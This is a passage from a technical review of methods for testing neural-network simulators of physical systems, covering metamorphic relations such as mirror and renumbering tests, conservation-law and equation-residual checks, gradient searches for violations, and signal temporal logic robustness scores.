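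Running an admitted relation gives one of six verdicts. Besides "pass" and "fail", the verdict can be "skip" if a precondition was missing, or "out of relation domain" if the transformation produced a case the relation does not cover. It is "numerical-tolerance issue" if the threshold or the resolution could explain the result, and "inconclusive" if the records are too incomplete to decide.

A violation counts as evidence against the model only if it is large relative to the tolerance and the transformed case lies inside the relation's domain. The mirror test measures how far a case lies outside the domain using the distance from each reflected mesh node to the nearest real one. This measure runs from 0 for a perfect match towards 1.

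### Mirror tests on flow around a cylinder

Li and colleagues applied this procedure to MeshGraphNets models of flow around a cylinder in a channel. They first renumbered the mesh nodes, which does not change the physical problem, and the predictions matched exactly.

The mirror test was harder to set up because the cylinder sits 7.2 millimetres off centre and some reflected nodes land about one mesh edge away from any real node. This mesh scored 0.51 on the domain measurement, so the exact relation did not apply. The researchers ran an approximate version as a stress test, and the network failed it in all 180 cases (six versions of the network, three flow sequences and ten frames each). In the pilot, the violation was about four times the error expected from the mismatched nodes. The mismatch could still be the cause, because the network might amplify its effect.

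They therefore built a symmetric mesh without a cylinder, on which every node has an exact mirror partner. They ran six versions of the network on three inputs each, and all 18 runs failed. In the pilot the relative violation was 1.10, so the two predictions differed by more than the size of a prediction. Controlling for the step that rescales the data changed this figure only from 1.1032 to 1.1014, which suggests that the learned weights cause the violation. A newly trained network without message passing also failed in all three runs.

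The mirror violation of 1.10 is hard to compare with the model's median one-step error of about 2%. The 2% is relative to the whole velocity field, most of which carries over from the input, while the 1.10 is probably relative only to the predicted change, as in the fault tests below. A large relative difference in a small change may barely affect the field. The symmetric mesh also lacks the cylinder that was present throughout training. The result shows that the network has not learned the symmetry, but not how large the violation would be in ordinary use.

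### Which relations catch which faults

To find out what the relations can detect, Li and colleagues put ten faults into the prediction pipeline, one at a time. They used three relations: node renumbering, the mirror test, and a check on how much fluid the prediction creates or destroys compared with the solver's field. They repeated each fault 30 times, with six versions of the network and five random seeds.

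| Fault | Caught by | Runs caught, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflow set to zero | Mass check | 30 |
| Nonzero velocity at the wall | Mass check | 30 |
| Output not converted back to physical units | Mass check | 30 |
| Horizontal and vertical velocity swapped | Mirror test | 30 |
| Mesh connections scrambled | Mirror test | 20 |
| Mesh connections dropped | None | 0 |
| Output doubled | None | 0 |
| Sign error in the time step | None | 0 |
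| Time step doubled | None | 0 |
| Vertical velocity set to zero | None | 0 |

The misses follow from the formula for *v*. Doubling both predictions or flipping both signs leaves their relative difference unchanged. A vertical velocity of zero is its own mirror image, so that fault passes the mirror test too. When the researchers set the vertical velocity to zero at only some of the nodes, chosen by node number, the renumbering test caught the fault every time, even at 99% of nodes, but it missed every time at 100%.

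The healthy model already failed the mirror test, so the test could detect faults only by comparison with that model. The researchers counted a fault as caught if it raised the violation by more than half. Someone with a single network of unknown quality has no healthy model to compare it with.

### Relations that fix only the direction of a change

For some systems, nobody knows an exact symmetry, but experts know whether the output should rise or fall when an input changes. Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested models that predict river flow from weather in *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*. One was an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory through a time series, trained on 671 river basins in the United States. The other two were conventional models built from simplified equations for soil, snow and groundwater.

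The researchers separately raised all rainfall by 10% and all temperatures by 1 °C. More rain should increase the flow. In warm, low-lying basins, more heat should reduce the flow by increasing evaporation, apart from brief shifts in the timing of floods. In snowy basins, more heat should bring the spring melt forward, so that flow rises earlier and then falls. They chose 12 basins in which every model fitted past data very well.

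All the models passed the rainfall test. But in the warm basins, the LSTM often predicted more flow after warming, especially during floods. Retraining it on the 515 basins below 1,000 metres or the 361 below 500 metres did not fix this, but retraining it on the 211 below 300 metres did. All these versions fitted past data very well, so the usual accuracy scores could not have revealed the problem.

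Reichert and colleagues distinguish four outcomes. A test can pass with the models agreeing, or pass with the models differing in the size of the response. It can fail for only some models, as the temperature test did. A failure in which all the models agree is the hardest to interpret, because either the models share a flaw or the experts' expectation is wrong. The expectation can't be wrong when it follows from an exact symmetry of known equations, but the temperature test also assumes that 1 °C of warming does not change the vegetation or soil.

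*HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns such expectations into 37 automatic tests, 18 of which compare two or more runs of the same case. It includes a test only if exact reference models pass it and deliberately broken ones fail it. A flood-forecasting LSTM could run 11 of the tests and failed six of them. In one failure, adding a 120-millimetre storm lowered the predicted runoff on a later day.

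Another failure looks more like a misapplied relation. Switching between hourly and daily records of the same month of weather changed the LSTM's total runoff by 74% of the rainfall. The network has no input for the length of a time step, so it treats each hourly record as a day. By the standards of the cylinder-flow study, this case lies outside the relation's domain, but it is still a useful warning for anyone who might feed the network hourly data.

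### Admitting a relation only where a solver agrees

A solver can check that a relation holds before a tester uses it on a neural network. Nair, Peng and Ravindran (2026), in *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates*, did this for neural networks that predict the best solution to an optimization problem, such as the cheapest generator settings for a power grid. They solved the original and transformed problems with a conventional solver and kept the pair only if both runs succeeded, the two costs agreed after allowing for any known difference, and separate checks confirmed that the solutions met the constraints.

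A relation that is correct on paper can fail this check. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Adding a city halfway along one leg of the best trip should not change the trip's length. But the solver rounds distances to whole numbers, and the researchers could confirm the relation in only 687 of 1,000 cases with 20 cities and 578 with 100, even though the solver found a certified best trip every time. The researchers also had to check that deleting the new city from the new trip gave back a best trip for the original cities.

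The same check would suit simulators of physical systems. Running a solver on both the original and the shifted flow would reveal a missing sign change or a forgotten drift before it was mistaken for a network error. Each pair takes two solver runs, but can be reused for every network that does the same job.

Microsoft's grid model GridSFM-Open violated each of 13 admitted relations on at least one of five grids. Renumbering the connection points of a 14-point grid changed one of its predicted values by about 30,000 times the threshold for rounding error. Copies of the models with random weights failed nearly the same set of relations, so the violations come from how the networks encode the grid. For example, GridSFM-Open gives some lines a positive or negative sign depending on how the points they connect are numbered.

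A model can break a metamorphic relation often and still give nearly correct answers. Rotating or mirroring the map changed the length of the trip that the routing network POMO found in 12.7% of cases with 20 cities and 89.5% of cases with 100. Yet its trips were on average only 0.023% and 0.348% longer than the best ones, respectively.

Optimization problems may also have several equally good answers, so two different predictions can both be right. Nair and colleagues therefore compare the lengths of trips instead of the order of the cities. Physical problems can also have several correct answers. A ruler pressed from both ends may bow left or right, so a tester who compares shapes directly might report a false violation.

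### Searching over inputs and transformations together

These studies tested chosen or randomly sampled inputs instead of using the optimizing searches described earlier, and testing too few inputs could miss violations. Another grid model passed eight relations in every early sample, but Nair and colleagues found violations of two of them when they sampled further. In *HydroTuring*, a deliberately broken model whose runoff could never exceed 25 millimetres a day passed the extreme-rain test on four of ten random weather records.

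An optimizing search would look for the input *x* and transformation *T* with the largest violation:

maximize *v*(*x*, *T*), with both *x* and *Tx* in the feasible set *X*.

Without the condition on *Tx*, the search could select a frame moving at 1,000 metres per second, which is physically valid but irrelevant to a simulator of slow flows.

If *T* has a continuous setting, such as the frame speed *V*, the search can treat the setting as one more input. For a fixed linear *T*, let *d* = *ρf*(*Tx*) − *f*(*x*). The gradient of ½‖*d*‖² with respect to *x* is

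*T*<sup>T</sup>*J*(*Tx*)<sup>T</sup>*ρ*<sup>T</sup>*d* − *J*(*x*)<sup>T</sup>*d*,

where a superscript T marks a transpose and *J* describes how the network's output responds to its input. This has the same form as the gradient of the solver score, but both terms come from the network. Each search step therefore needs two runs and two backward passes, and no solver or adjoint.

With a finite set of transformations, the tester can search each one separately, and a few may be enough. Suppose that *A* and *B* are rotations or reflections, which preserve the size of a field. By the triangle inequality,

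‖*f*(*ABx*) − *ABf*(*x*)‖ ≤ ‖*f*(*ABx*) − *Af*(*Bx*)‖ + ‖*f*(*Bx*) − *Bf*(*x*)‖.

If a transformation applies *B* and then *A*, its violation at *x* is at most the violation for *A* at *Bx* plus the violation for *B* at *x*. Each of the 48 symmetries of a cubic grid combines at most nine reflections, each of which swaps *x* with *y*, swaps *y* with *z*, or reverses *x*. So if any of the 48 gives a violation of *W* on some input, one of these three reflections gives at least *W*/9 on some input. The tester can search three transformations instead of 48, provided that the feasible set contains the reflected versions of all its inputs.

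### Symmetries built into the network

Some networks satisfy a relation whatever their weights. A message-passing network that adds up the messages from neighbouring nodes gets the same sum in any order, so renumbering the nodes cannot affect the result. Li and colleagues saw this on a second task, air flow around a wing, where the network had a large one-step error after a short training run but passed all 60 renumbering tests. Their Fourier neural operators passed all 24 translation tests and failed all 24 tests of a conservation law.

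Developers can add a symmetry to any network. If *T* is a mirror reflection, averaging the ordinary prediction with the mirrored one gives

*f*<sub>avg</sub>(*x*) = ½[*f*(*x*) + *Tf*(*Tx*)].

Let *T* be a reflection and *f*<sub>avg</sub>(*x*) = ½[*f*(*x*) + *Tf*(*Tx*)] the average of a network's prediction and its mirrored counterpart. Replacing *x* with *Tx* gives ½[*f*(*Tx*) + *Tf*(*x*)], which equals *Tf*<sub>avg</sub>(*x*) because reflecting twice changes nothing. The averaged network therefore passes every mirror test, even if *f* is inaccurate. Averaging cancels the errors on which the two predictions differ, but the errors they share remain, and the mirror test cannot detect them, just as an ensemble cannot detect an error common to all its members.

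POMO has a similar option that tries all eight rotations and reflections of the map and keeps the shortest trip. This removes the failures on rotated maps, apart from rare rounding ties. With 100 cities, however, the network still failed in 23% of cases when the researchers added a copy of an existing city, and in 29% when they added a midpoint.

Built-in symmetry can force a wrong answer. The ruler pressed from both ends is symmetric, so a network with exact mirror symmetry and a single output must predict a symmetric shape. The only such shape is straight, but a real ruler bows to one side. Nair and colleagues describe the same limitation for optimization problems.

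A tester can check whether a pass reflects what a network has learned by running the same relation on a copy with random weights. If the copy also passes, the network's design probably guarantees the result, and the tester should search using relations that the untrained copy fails.

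## Testing with conservation laws, equation residuals and known limits

A metamorphic test compares two predictions, but a tester can check many physical laws with only one, because these laws relate a prediction to its own input or to the governing equation. The search can then use the violation *v*(*x*) of the law as its score.

### Mass, momentum and energy

Suppose a gas simulator takes the density *ρ*, the velocity **u** and the internal energy per unit mass *e* in every grid cell, and predicts the same fields a time *τ* later. If each cell has volume Δ*V*, the totals are

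*M* = Σ *ρ*Δ*V*, **P** = Σ *ρ***u**Δ*V*, *E* = Σ *ρ*(½|**u**|² + *e*)Δ*V*.

In a closed system these should not change, so the scores are

*v<sub>M</sub>* = |*M*(*τ*) − *M*(0)| / *M*(0),

*v<sub>P</sub>* = |**P**(*τ*) − **P**(0)| / Σ *ρ*|**u**|Δ*V*,

*v<sub>E</sub>* = |*E*(*τ*) − *E*(0)| / |*E*(0)|.

The momentum score divides by the sum of each cell's initial mass times its initial speed, because a moving gas can have zero total momentum.

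Each conservation law holds only under certain conditions. Mass stays constant in any sealed box. Total energy stays constant only if no heat or work crosses the walls. Momentum stays constant only if no outside force acts on the gas. Walls exert such a force, so the momentum check works in a periodic box but not in a sealed one. Kinetic energy alone is not constant even in a periodic box, because viscosity turns it into heat.

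The energy score also fails when the energy it divides by is zero. For example, a pendulum of unit mass and length has energy ½*ω*² − *g* cos *θ*, where *θ* is its angle and *ω* its angular speed. This energy is zero if the pendulum is released at rest from the horizontal. Dividing by the range of energies in the test data instead avoids the problem.

In an open system, the tester compares the change with a budget:

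*M*(*τ*) − *M*(0) = ∫ (*F*<sub>in</sub> − *F*<sub>out</sub> + *S*) d*t*,

where *F*<sub>in</sub> and *F*<sub>out</sub> are the flows across the boundary and *S* is any source inside. For example, a tank that holds 100 kilograms, gains 2 per second and loses 1 per second must hold 110 after ten seconds. A prediction of 108 is wrong by only 1.8% of the total but by 20% of the change, and the second figure is more useful when a step changes the state very little.

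For a moving body, energy has a similar budget. If an outside force **F** drives the body and friction opposes it with a force −*γ***v**, then

*E*(*τ*) − *E*(0) = ∫ (**F**·**v** − *γ*|**v**|²) d*t*.

### Divergence and the equation residual

For an incompressible fluid, the tester can check every cell separately. On a two-dimensional grid with spacing *h*, horizontal velocity *u* and vertical velocity *w*, the divergence is

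*d<sub>i,j</sub>* = (*u*<sub>*i*+1,*j*</sub> − *u*<sub>*i*−1,*j*</sub> + *w*<sub>*i*,*j*+1</sub> − *w*<sub>*i*,*j*−1</sub>) / 2*h*.

The score is the root mean square of *d* over the grid, which may be slightly above zero even for a correct flow.

The residual uses the whole governing equation. For Burgers' equation with viscosity *ν*, a predicted velocity *û* has the residual

*r*(*x*, *t*) = ∂*û*/∂*t* + *û* ∂*û*/∂*x* − *ν* ∂²*û*/∂*x*².

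A prediction of zero everywhere has zero residual for any input, so the score must also include how far the prediction departs from the initial and boundary conditions, as the physics loss in *StablePDENet* does.

The term ∂*û*/∂*t* is hard to obtain from many simulators. Automatic differentiation gives it for a DeepONet that takes time as a coordinate, but not for a model that returns only the final state. For such a model, a tester can divide the change over a step by the step's length, but this average rate is close to the derivative only when the step is short. For example, suppose the equation is d*u*/d*t* = −*u* with *u*(0) = 1, and the tester uses the average of the first and last values for *u*. The exact solution then has a residual of 0.0008 over a step of length 0.1 and 0.052 over a step of length 1. With the longer step, the tester would mistake the check's own error for an error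 in the model, even if the model were perfect.

### Known limits

Other checks test whether predictions stay within physical bounds. A density cannot be negative, so the score is how far the lowest value falls below zero, max(0, −min *ρ<sub>i</sub>*). The share of one substance in a mixture must stay between 0 and 1. Breaking such bounds also further destabilizes a long rollout, according to *FluxNet*, which describes a network designed to respect them and conserve mass.

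A system at rest with nothing acting on it should stay at rest. For a fluid simulator *f*, the score is the size of *f*(0), the velocity it predicts from zero velocity and zero force. This test takes one run and no search. Similarly, a gas with uniform density and temperature must stay uniform whatever those two values are, which gives a family of inputs to search.

The entropy of an isolated system cannot fall. Suppose two equal metal blocks at 300 and 400 kelvin touch, and a network predicts 290 and 410. The total energy is right, but heat has flowed from cold to hot. The entropy has changed by *C* ln(290 × 410 / (300 × 400)) ≈ −0.009*C*, where *C* is the heat capacity of one block, so the prediction passes the energy check but fails the entropy check.

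If waves travel at a speed of at most *c*, changing the input in one small region cannot affect the output farther than *cτ* from that region after a time *τ*. The tester runs the simulator with and without the change and looks for differences beyond that distance. Fourier neural operators can easily break this limit because a single layer links distant points. The check does not apply to the heat equation or to incompressible flow, where any change has an immediate effect everywhere.

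| Check | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Total mass | Density at the start and end |
| Total momentum | Density and velocity at the start and end |
| Total energy | Density, velocity and temperature or pressure at the start and end |
| Budget of an open system | The relevant totals, plus boundary flows, sources and friction throughout the interval |
| Divergence | Velocity at one moment |
| Residual of a steady equation | The predicted field and the equation's coefficients |
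| Residual of a time-dependent equation | The field at closely spaced times, or as a function of continuous time |
| Positive density | Density at one moment |
| Entropy | Density and temperature or pressure at the start and end |
| Signal speed | Outputs of two runs |

A network that returns only one number, such as the lift of a wing, supports almost none of these checks.

### Searches that climb the residual

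The residual can be computed without knowing the correct answer, and a program can differentiate it, so it is a natural score for gradient ascent. Several groups have built such searches, mostly to choose training points.

The simplest case is a physics-informed network that solves a single problem and takes only positions and times as inputs. In *Adversarial Training for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) used projected gradient ascent to move these input points towards places where the residual is large, then trained the network there. They called the method AT-PINN, and renamed it WbAR in a later version of the work. The gradient can lead points into small regions of failure that random sampling rarely hits. Points that start near the initial time drift forward, because the network is already accurate there and the nearest large residuals lie later.

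*RAMS* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended this to neural operators, where the search changes a whole input function. Unconstrained gradient steps would make the function jagged, so the method smooths it by replacing each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights come from the random process that generated the training functions. Unlike the projections described earlier, this averaging also alters functions that were already smooth, flattening their peaks.

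For a physics-informed network solving Burgers' equation, using gradient steps to move randomly placed points toward higher residuals cut the average error from 18.1% to 1.0%. For operators trained on solver data, the team first moved the inputs toward higher residuals, then ran the solver only on the resulting inputs. In a wave problem, this reduced the error by up to 63% compared with the same number of random training cases. More steps did not always help, since with 100 training cases, 200 gradient steps per round gave a lower error than 400.

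*StablePDENet* searches with 40 gradient steps and reuses each batch of inputs it finds for 1,000 training steps. For one of its equations, the search adjusts only the strengths of a few smooth waves, which keeps grid-scale noise out of the input. To test the finished networks, however, the paper switches to the old-answer score, one of the three that Sun compared. It runs that search against the standard network only, then gives the same changed inputs to all three networks, with fresh solver answers. On the heat equation, at the smaller of two permitted changes, the standard network's error rose from 1.2% to 54%, while the error of *StablePDENet*'s own network rose from 2.3% to 2.7%. Because the search did not target that network, its worst-case error is probably higher.

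### Searches for a broken conservation law

There appear to be only two published searches for inputs on which a simulator breaks a conservation law. Dai and colleagues included one among their turbulence searches and used what it found as training data. In the other, Baheri and Laguna Peralta (*Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?*, 2026) reported the violation itself as their result.

The simulators predict how the concentration *u* of a substance changes as it drifts, spreads and decays around a ring. Without a source, the average concentration *M* cannot rise. The decay rate varied in the training data and was not given to the networks, so the tester could not calculate how much *M* should fall, but could still require *M*(*f*(*u*)) ≤ *M*(*u*) + 0.05, where *f*(*u*) is the network's prediction. The allowed inputs were all concentration profiles with values between 0 and 5 whose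 neighbouring values differed by at most 15/*N*, where *N* is the number of grid points, so a rise from 0 to 5 took up at least a third of the ring.

The researchers compared three searches on ten tiny Fourier neural operators with 85 to 117 parameters:

- 5,000 random inputs.
- Gradient ascent with ten restarts of 100 steps.
- Z3, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist.

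Z3 can handle such a network exactly, since its Fourier layers are linear once the weights and grid are fixed. For each of the ten networks, it found an input that broke the mass rule, by between 0.12 and 0.64. On seven of them it found the largest violation of the three methods, 1.1 to 1.6 times the one from gradient ascent and 1.2 to 2.5 times the one from random inputs.

Much of Z3's advantage may come from a weak gradient search. Six of the ten networks were entirely linear, so the rise in mass is a linear function of the input. The limits on the input are linear too, so every local maximum is also a global one. Gradient ascent with enough steps and an exact projection should therefore find the same worst case as Z3. Standard linear programming software would also find it. On the four nonlinear networks, gradient ascent found violations of 0.58 to 0.66, while Z3's ranged from 0.12 to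 0.64.

Unlike gradient ascent, Z3 can prove that a network never breaks a rule on a given set of inputs. For the rule that concentrations must not become negative, it proved two of the linear networks safe for every input in the set with values of at least 0.1 and found counterexamples for the other four. It found a counterexample for one of the four nonlinear networks and ran out of time on the other three, although gradient ascent found negative concentrations on all four. The dense matrices that Z3 needs are already far too large for it at 128 grid points and 32 channels. The networks were also barely trained. The researchers fitted only the last layer, on 500 examples, so the fact that all ten broke the mass rule indicates little about how often a well-trained simulator does.

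### Energy drift in learned simulators

Most measurements of conservation violations come from ordinary rollouts without a search. In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model to predict the motion of a projectile, a pendulum and a mass on a spring. Like GenCast, the model removes noise step by step. Each trajectory covers one second in 200 steps. After every step, they nudged the state towards its original energy, as estimated by another network.

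The rollouts were accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.00034 for the pendulum. But the predicted pendulum's energy had a standard deviation of 0.023 along a trajectory, about 36,000 times that of the true motion. The ratios for the projectile and the spring were 7,500 and 23,000.

These ratios exaggerate the failure. The true energy is constant, so its measured variation of 0.0000006 is only numerical error, and a more precise reference would make the ratio even larger. By the paper's formula, the pendulum's energy lies between about −9.8 and 4.5 across its starting states, and a standard deviation of 0.023 is 0.16% of that range. That is a small violation over one second, roughly half a swing, though it could build up over many swings.

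Bukowski and colleagues also tried to have a network discover the conserved quantity by rewarding any output that stayed constant along a trajectory. *Noether Networks* (Alet, Doblar and colleagues, 2021) had pointed out that a network can satisfy this by always returning the same number, so they also required the output to differ between trajectories. For the pendulum and the spring, the output still had almost no correlation with the energy (*R*² below 0.001). With a weak hint about the correct energy at the start of each trajectory, *R*² rose to at least 0.996. A tester should therefore take the conservation law from known physics instead of having a network discover it.

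Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*, tracked energy for much longer. They trained networks to predict one step in the motion of three bodies attracting each other by gravity, then ran each network for 2,000 steps from 192 starting states. The table gives the median energy drift as a fraction of the starting energy.

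| Model | 100 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | Runs that ended in invalid numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2.6 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 61 |
| Trained with a weak energy penalty | 3.3 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 123 |
| Trained with a strong energy penalty | 0.011 | 0.33 | 115 to over 10,000 | 0 |
| Neural ODE (learns rates of change) | 0.08 | 300 to 4,000 | over 10,000 | 0 |
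| Symplectic model | 0.40 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 0 |

The symplectic model learns an energy function and updates positions and momenta in a way that nearly conserves it. That learned energy is not the true energy, which still drifted by 710%. The model with the strong penalty looked 36 times better than the symplectic model after 100 steps but was far worse after 2,000. A tester who checks energy over a short rollout can therefore misrank models for a long one.

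The researchers then reversed the sign of gravity so that the bodies repelled each other, a case absent from every model's training data. The symplectic model stayed stable, but its simulated bodies still moved as if they attracted each other. A version built so that its force is proportional to the strength of gravity followed the new law at all three strengths tested.

Whether an energy check would detect the wrong law depends on which energy formula it uses. A model that follows the attractive law exactly keeps *K* + *V* constant, where *K* is the kinetic energy and *V* is the potential energy under attraction. The true energy under repulsion is *K* − *V*, which then changes by twice as much as *V* does. A check that uses the energy for the reversed law would therefore show a large violation, while a check that uses the model's own learned energy would show almost none.

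### Naming the law that failed

A tester who checks several laws separately also learns which one failed. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, applied this idea to ordinary simulation programs for two robot-like systems, a two-link pendulum called Acrobot and an arm called Reacher. They wrote each law as a polynomial *p*(*x*) in the state *x*. Some laws hold at every moment, such as cos²*θ* + sin²*θ* − 1 = 0 or the geometry that links joint angles to the position of the fingertip. For these, the score is

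*r* = RMS(*p*(*x*)) / RMS(‖*x*‖<sup>*k*</sup>),

where *k* is the degree of the polynomial and RMS is the root mean square over the data. For a conserved quantity such as energy, the standard deviation of *p* along a trajectory replaces the numerator. A statistical test then compares each score with its normal variation in a correct simulator.

The researchers introduced 15 faults one at a time, such as a link mass of 1.3 instead of 1.0, a missing force term or two swapped outputs. Without measurement noise, the method found all 15, identified the right law each time and reported no faults in two healthy simulators. With noise of 0.001, it found 12 and identified the right law for each. A further step, which fits the physical constants to the data, identified which constant was wrong in all seven faults of this type without noise, but in only two with noise. A standard statistical test given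 the same scores identified the right law for 14 of the 15 faults, so most of the benefit comes from having a separate score for each law.

Energy conservation was not a useful test at Acrobot's standard time step of 0.2, because the correct simulator's energy drifted by 0.36%, more than the violation caused by a 30% error in a link's mass or length. With a step of 0.05, the drift fell to 0.0004%, and the method could locate errors in these constants as small as 0.1%.

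### Laws that the developers built in

A conservation check can't distinguish good predictions from bad ones if the network is built to always pass it. *Conservation-Constrained Fourier Neural Operators for Physically Consistent PDE Simulation* (Jain, Bansal and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) adds a projection to the output of a Fourier neural operator to remove the divergence from the predicted velocity. The ordinary operator had a divergence of about 3.0, a version trained with a penalty on the equation's residual had about 0.01, and the projected one had about 0.00001. The projected operator only matched the accuracy of the other two, even though its divergence was about 300,000 times lower than the ordinary operator's.

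The projection formula explains why. Let **w** be the raw prediction, **u** = **w** − ∇*φ* the projected one and **u**\* the correct flow. In a periodic box, the two parts of the error are perpendicular, so

‖**w** − **u**\*‖² = ‖∇*φ*‖² + ‖**u** − **u**\*‖².

The projection removes the only part of the error that the divergence check can detect and leaves the rest untouched. The projected prediction is never worse than the raw one, but it is hardly better if the removed part was small. If training also ran through the projection, scoring the raw output **w** does not restore the test, because training did not constrain the part that the projection discards.

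Developers can also make the network predict a single field *ψ* and calculate the velocity as (∂*ψ*/∂*y*, −∂*ψ*/∂*x*). Its divergence is ∂²*ψ*/∂*x*∂*y* − ∂²*ψ*/∂*y*∂*x* = 0 for any *ψ*, and *Learning Autoregressive Neural Operators on Solver-Defined Physical Constraint Manifolds* (2026) notes that only the error of the numerical derivatives remains. The exact Fourier projection is mainly used for periodic boxes. *Exactness Matters for Physical Rule Enforcement* (2026) gives flows through tubes and around cylinders as cases where it is unavailable, and the divergence check is more useful there.

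Building in a law can still greatly improve accuracy. Yadav, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Neural Surrogate for Domain Growth Prediction in Systems with Conserved Kinetics*, studied two mixed substances that separate over time. The average composition cannot change, so their network adds the same constant to every cell of each prediction to restore the input's average. After about 2,000 rollout steps, this network still had an *R*² above 0.8. A version trained with only a penalty for changing the average had an *R*² near zero, and its average composition had drifted by about 0.05.

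That drift is roughly 0.000025 per step. The penalty squares it, giving less than 0.000000001, so the drift had almost no effect on training. A one-step test with an ordinary tolerance would also miss it, but a check over the whole rollout would catch it. Even with the constant added, errors remained in the boundaries between the two substances, and the check on average composition cannot detect them.

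A penalty can also do harm. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael trained 84 networks to predict Acrobot's motion, with penalties of different strengths for breaking its exact laws. Without a penalty, rollouts diverged from the true motion after about 46 steps. No penalty strength delayed this, and the strongest made it happen 37 steps sooner. The strongest penalty also increased the one-step error 64-fold while reducing the violation by only 21%. Among the networks trained without a penalty, the violation had a lower rank correlation with long-run accuracy than the ordinary validation error did (0.77 against 0.93), but a tester can calculate the violation without correct answers.

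If a network was trained with a penalty for breaking a law, the search can try inputs unlike the training inputs and calculate the residual at points that training did not use. If the law is built into the network, the search needs to test a different law. For example, a network that corrects the total mass can still predict negative values in individual cells, and correcting those cells can break the mass balance. If three cells hold −0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, their total is 1.0, and setting the negative one to zero raises it to 1.2.

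Jain and colleagues also limited how much energy the flow could gain per step, which kept rollouts stable for 17% to 52% longer than with the ordinary operator. In a flow driven by an outside force, however, the network underestimated the growth in energy by 67% to 84% at the last step. A check for sudden jumps in energy would miss this error because the limit prevents such jumps. Comparing the energy gained with the work done by the force, minus the loss to viscosity, could expose the error.

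## Writing physical limits in temporal logic

Most conservation checks compare the end of a rollout with its start or look at one predicted field. Other physical limits concern the order and timing of events during the rollout. A hot part in a cool room must come close to room temperature within a certain time and then stay there. In a stirred tank of ice and water, the water must stay near 0 °C until the ice has melted. Signal temporal logic (STL), which computer scientists developed for checking machines and control systems, is a notation for requirements like these. It includes a rule that turns each requirement into one number, which a search can lower to find violations.

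### Always, eventually and until

An STL requirement starts from thresholds on signals. A signal is any quantity that the tester can calculate at each moment of a rollout, such as the total mass or the highest temperature. "And", "or" and "not" combine thresholds, and three operators add time:

- **always**<sub>[*a*,*b*]</sub> *φ* means that *φ* holds at every moment from *a* to *b* time units from now.
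- **eventually**<sub>[*a*,*b*]</sub> *φ* means that *φ* holds at some moment in that window.
- *φ* **until**<sub>[*a*,*b*]</sub> *ψ* means that *ψ* becomes true at some moment in the window and *φ* holds up to then.

For the tank of ice, with time in minutes, the requirement could be

(water temperature ≤ 1 °C) until<sub>[0,60]</sub> (ice mass ≤ 0.01 kg).

An "always" would be wrong here, because the water may warm up once the ice has gone. The formula also requires the ice to melt within an hour, so the tester has to know that the heater is strong enough to do that.

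### The robustness score

A yes-or-no verdict gives an optimizer nothing to improve until it happens to find a failure. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, replaced it with a signed measure of how far a signal is from changing the verdict. The usual way to calculate such a score works from the inside of the formula outwards, as Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, set out:

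| Requirement | Score at time *t* |
|---|---|
| *x* ≤ *c* | *c* − *x*(*t*) |
| not *φ* | Minus the score of *φ* |
| *φ* and *ψ* | The smaller of the two scores |
| *φ* or *ψ* | The larger of the two scores |
| always<sub>[*a*,*b*]</sub> *φ* | The lowest score of *φ* between *t* + *a* and *t* + *b* |
| eventually<sub>[*a*,*b*]</sub> *φ* | The highest score of *φ* between *t* + *a* and *t* + *b* |
| *φ* until<sub>[*a*,*b*]</sub> *ψ* | For each moment in the window, the smaller of the score of *ψ* then and the lowest score of *φ* so far; then the highest of these |

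A positive score means that the signal meets the requirement, and a negative score means that it breaks it.

Suppose the mass in a closed box must stay within 1% of its starting value for the whole rollout, where 1% is more than the measurement error. In temporal logic, this requirement is written always<sub>[0,*T*]</sub> (drift ≤ 1%). If the drift at four successive times is 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.7% and 0.5%, the margins are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 percentage points, and the score is the smallest margin, +0.3. If the drift is 0.1%, 0.6%, 1.2% and 0.8%, the score is −0.2. A check only at the end of the rollout would have passed this second trace. For a single "always", the score is the tolerance minus the peak drift, so minimizing the score is equivalent to maximizing the peak drift.

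Donzé and Maler show that if a trace scores +0.3, any other trace whose margins stay within 0.3 of the first trace's at every moment also meets the requirement. A trace can sometimes change by more than its score and still meet the requirement. For example, every temperature satisfies "above 20 °C or below 25 °C", but at 22 °C the score is only 3.

### A limit with a deadline

A metal part at 80 °C cools in air at 20 °C, and its excess temperature is 60e<sup>−*t*/2.5</sup> degrees after *t* minutes. A tester could require it to settle as follows:

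eventually<sub>[0,10]</sub> always<sub>[0,5]</sub> (|*T* − 20| ≤ 2).

Some five-minute stretch that begins in the first ten minutes must stay within 2 degrees of room temperature, 20 °C. The true temperature is 1.1 degrees above room temperature after ten minutes and still falling, so the correct solution scores +0.9. A simulator might instead predict a temperature that falls by one degree a minute, reaches 20 °C at minute 8 and then climbs at the same rate. The best five-minute stretch of that prediction runs from minute 5.5 to minute 10.5 and deviates from room temperature by up to 2.5 degrees, so the score is −0.5. Without the "always", the same prediction would score +2, because it touches 20 °C once.

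The score measures how far a signal clears a threshold but not how close it came to missing a deadline. If a car must reach a speed of 80 within ten seconds, one that peaks at 100 after two seconds and one that peaks at 100 after nine both score 20. Donzé and Maler therefore define a separate time robustness, which measures how far events could shift earlier or later without changing whether the requirement is met. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (2015) instead adds averaged versions of the time operators, so that timing affects the score.

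### How control engineers search

Control engineers use the score to look for inputs that make a simulated machine break its specification. They describe each input signal by its values at a few points in time, run the simulation, calculate the score, and let an optimizer choose new values that should lower the score. The search stops when a score falls below zero or the budget runs out.

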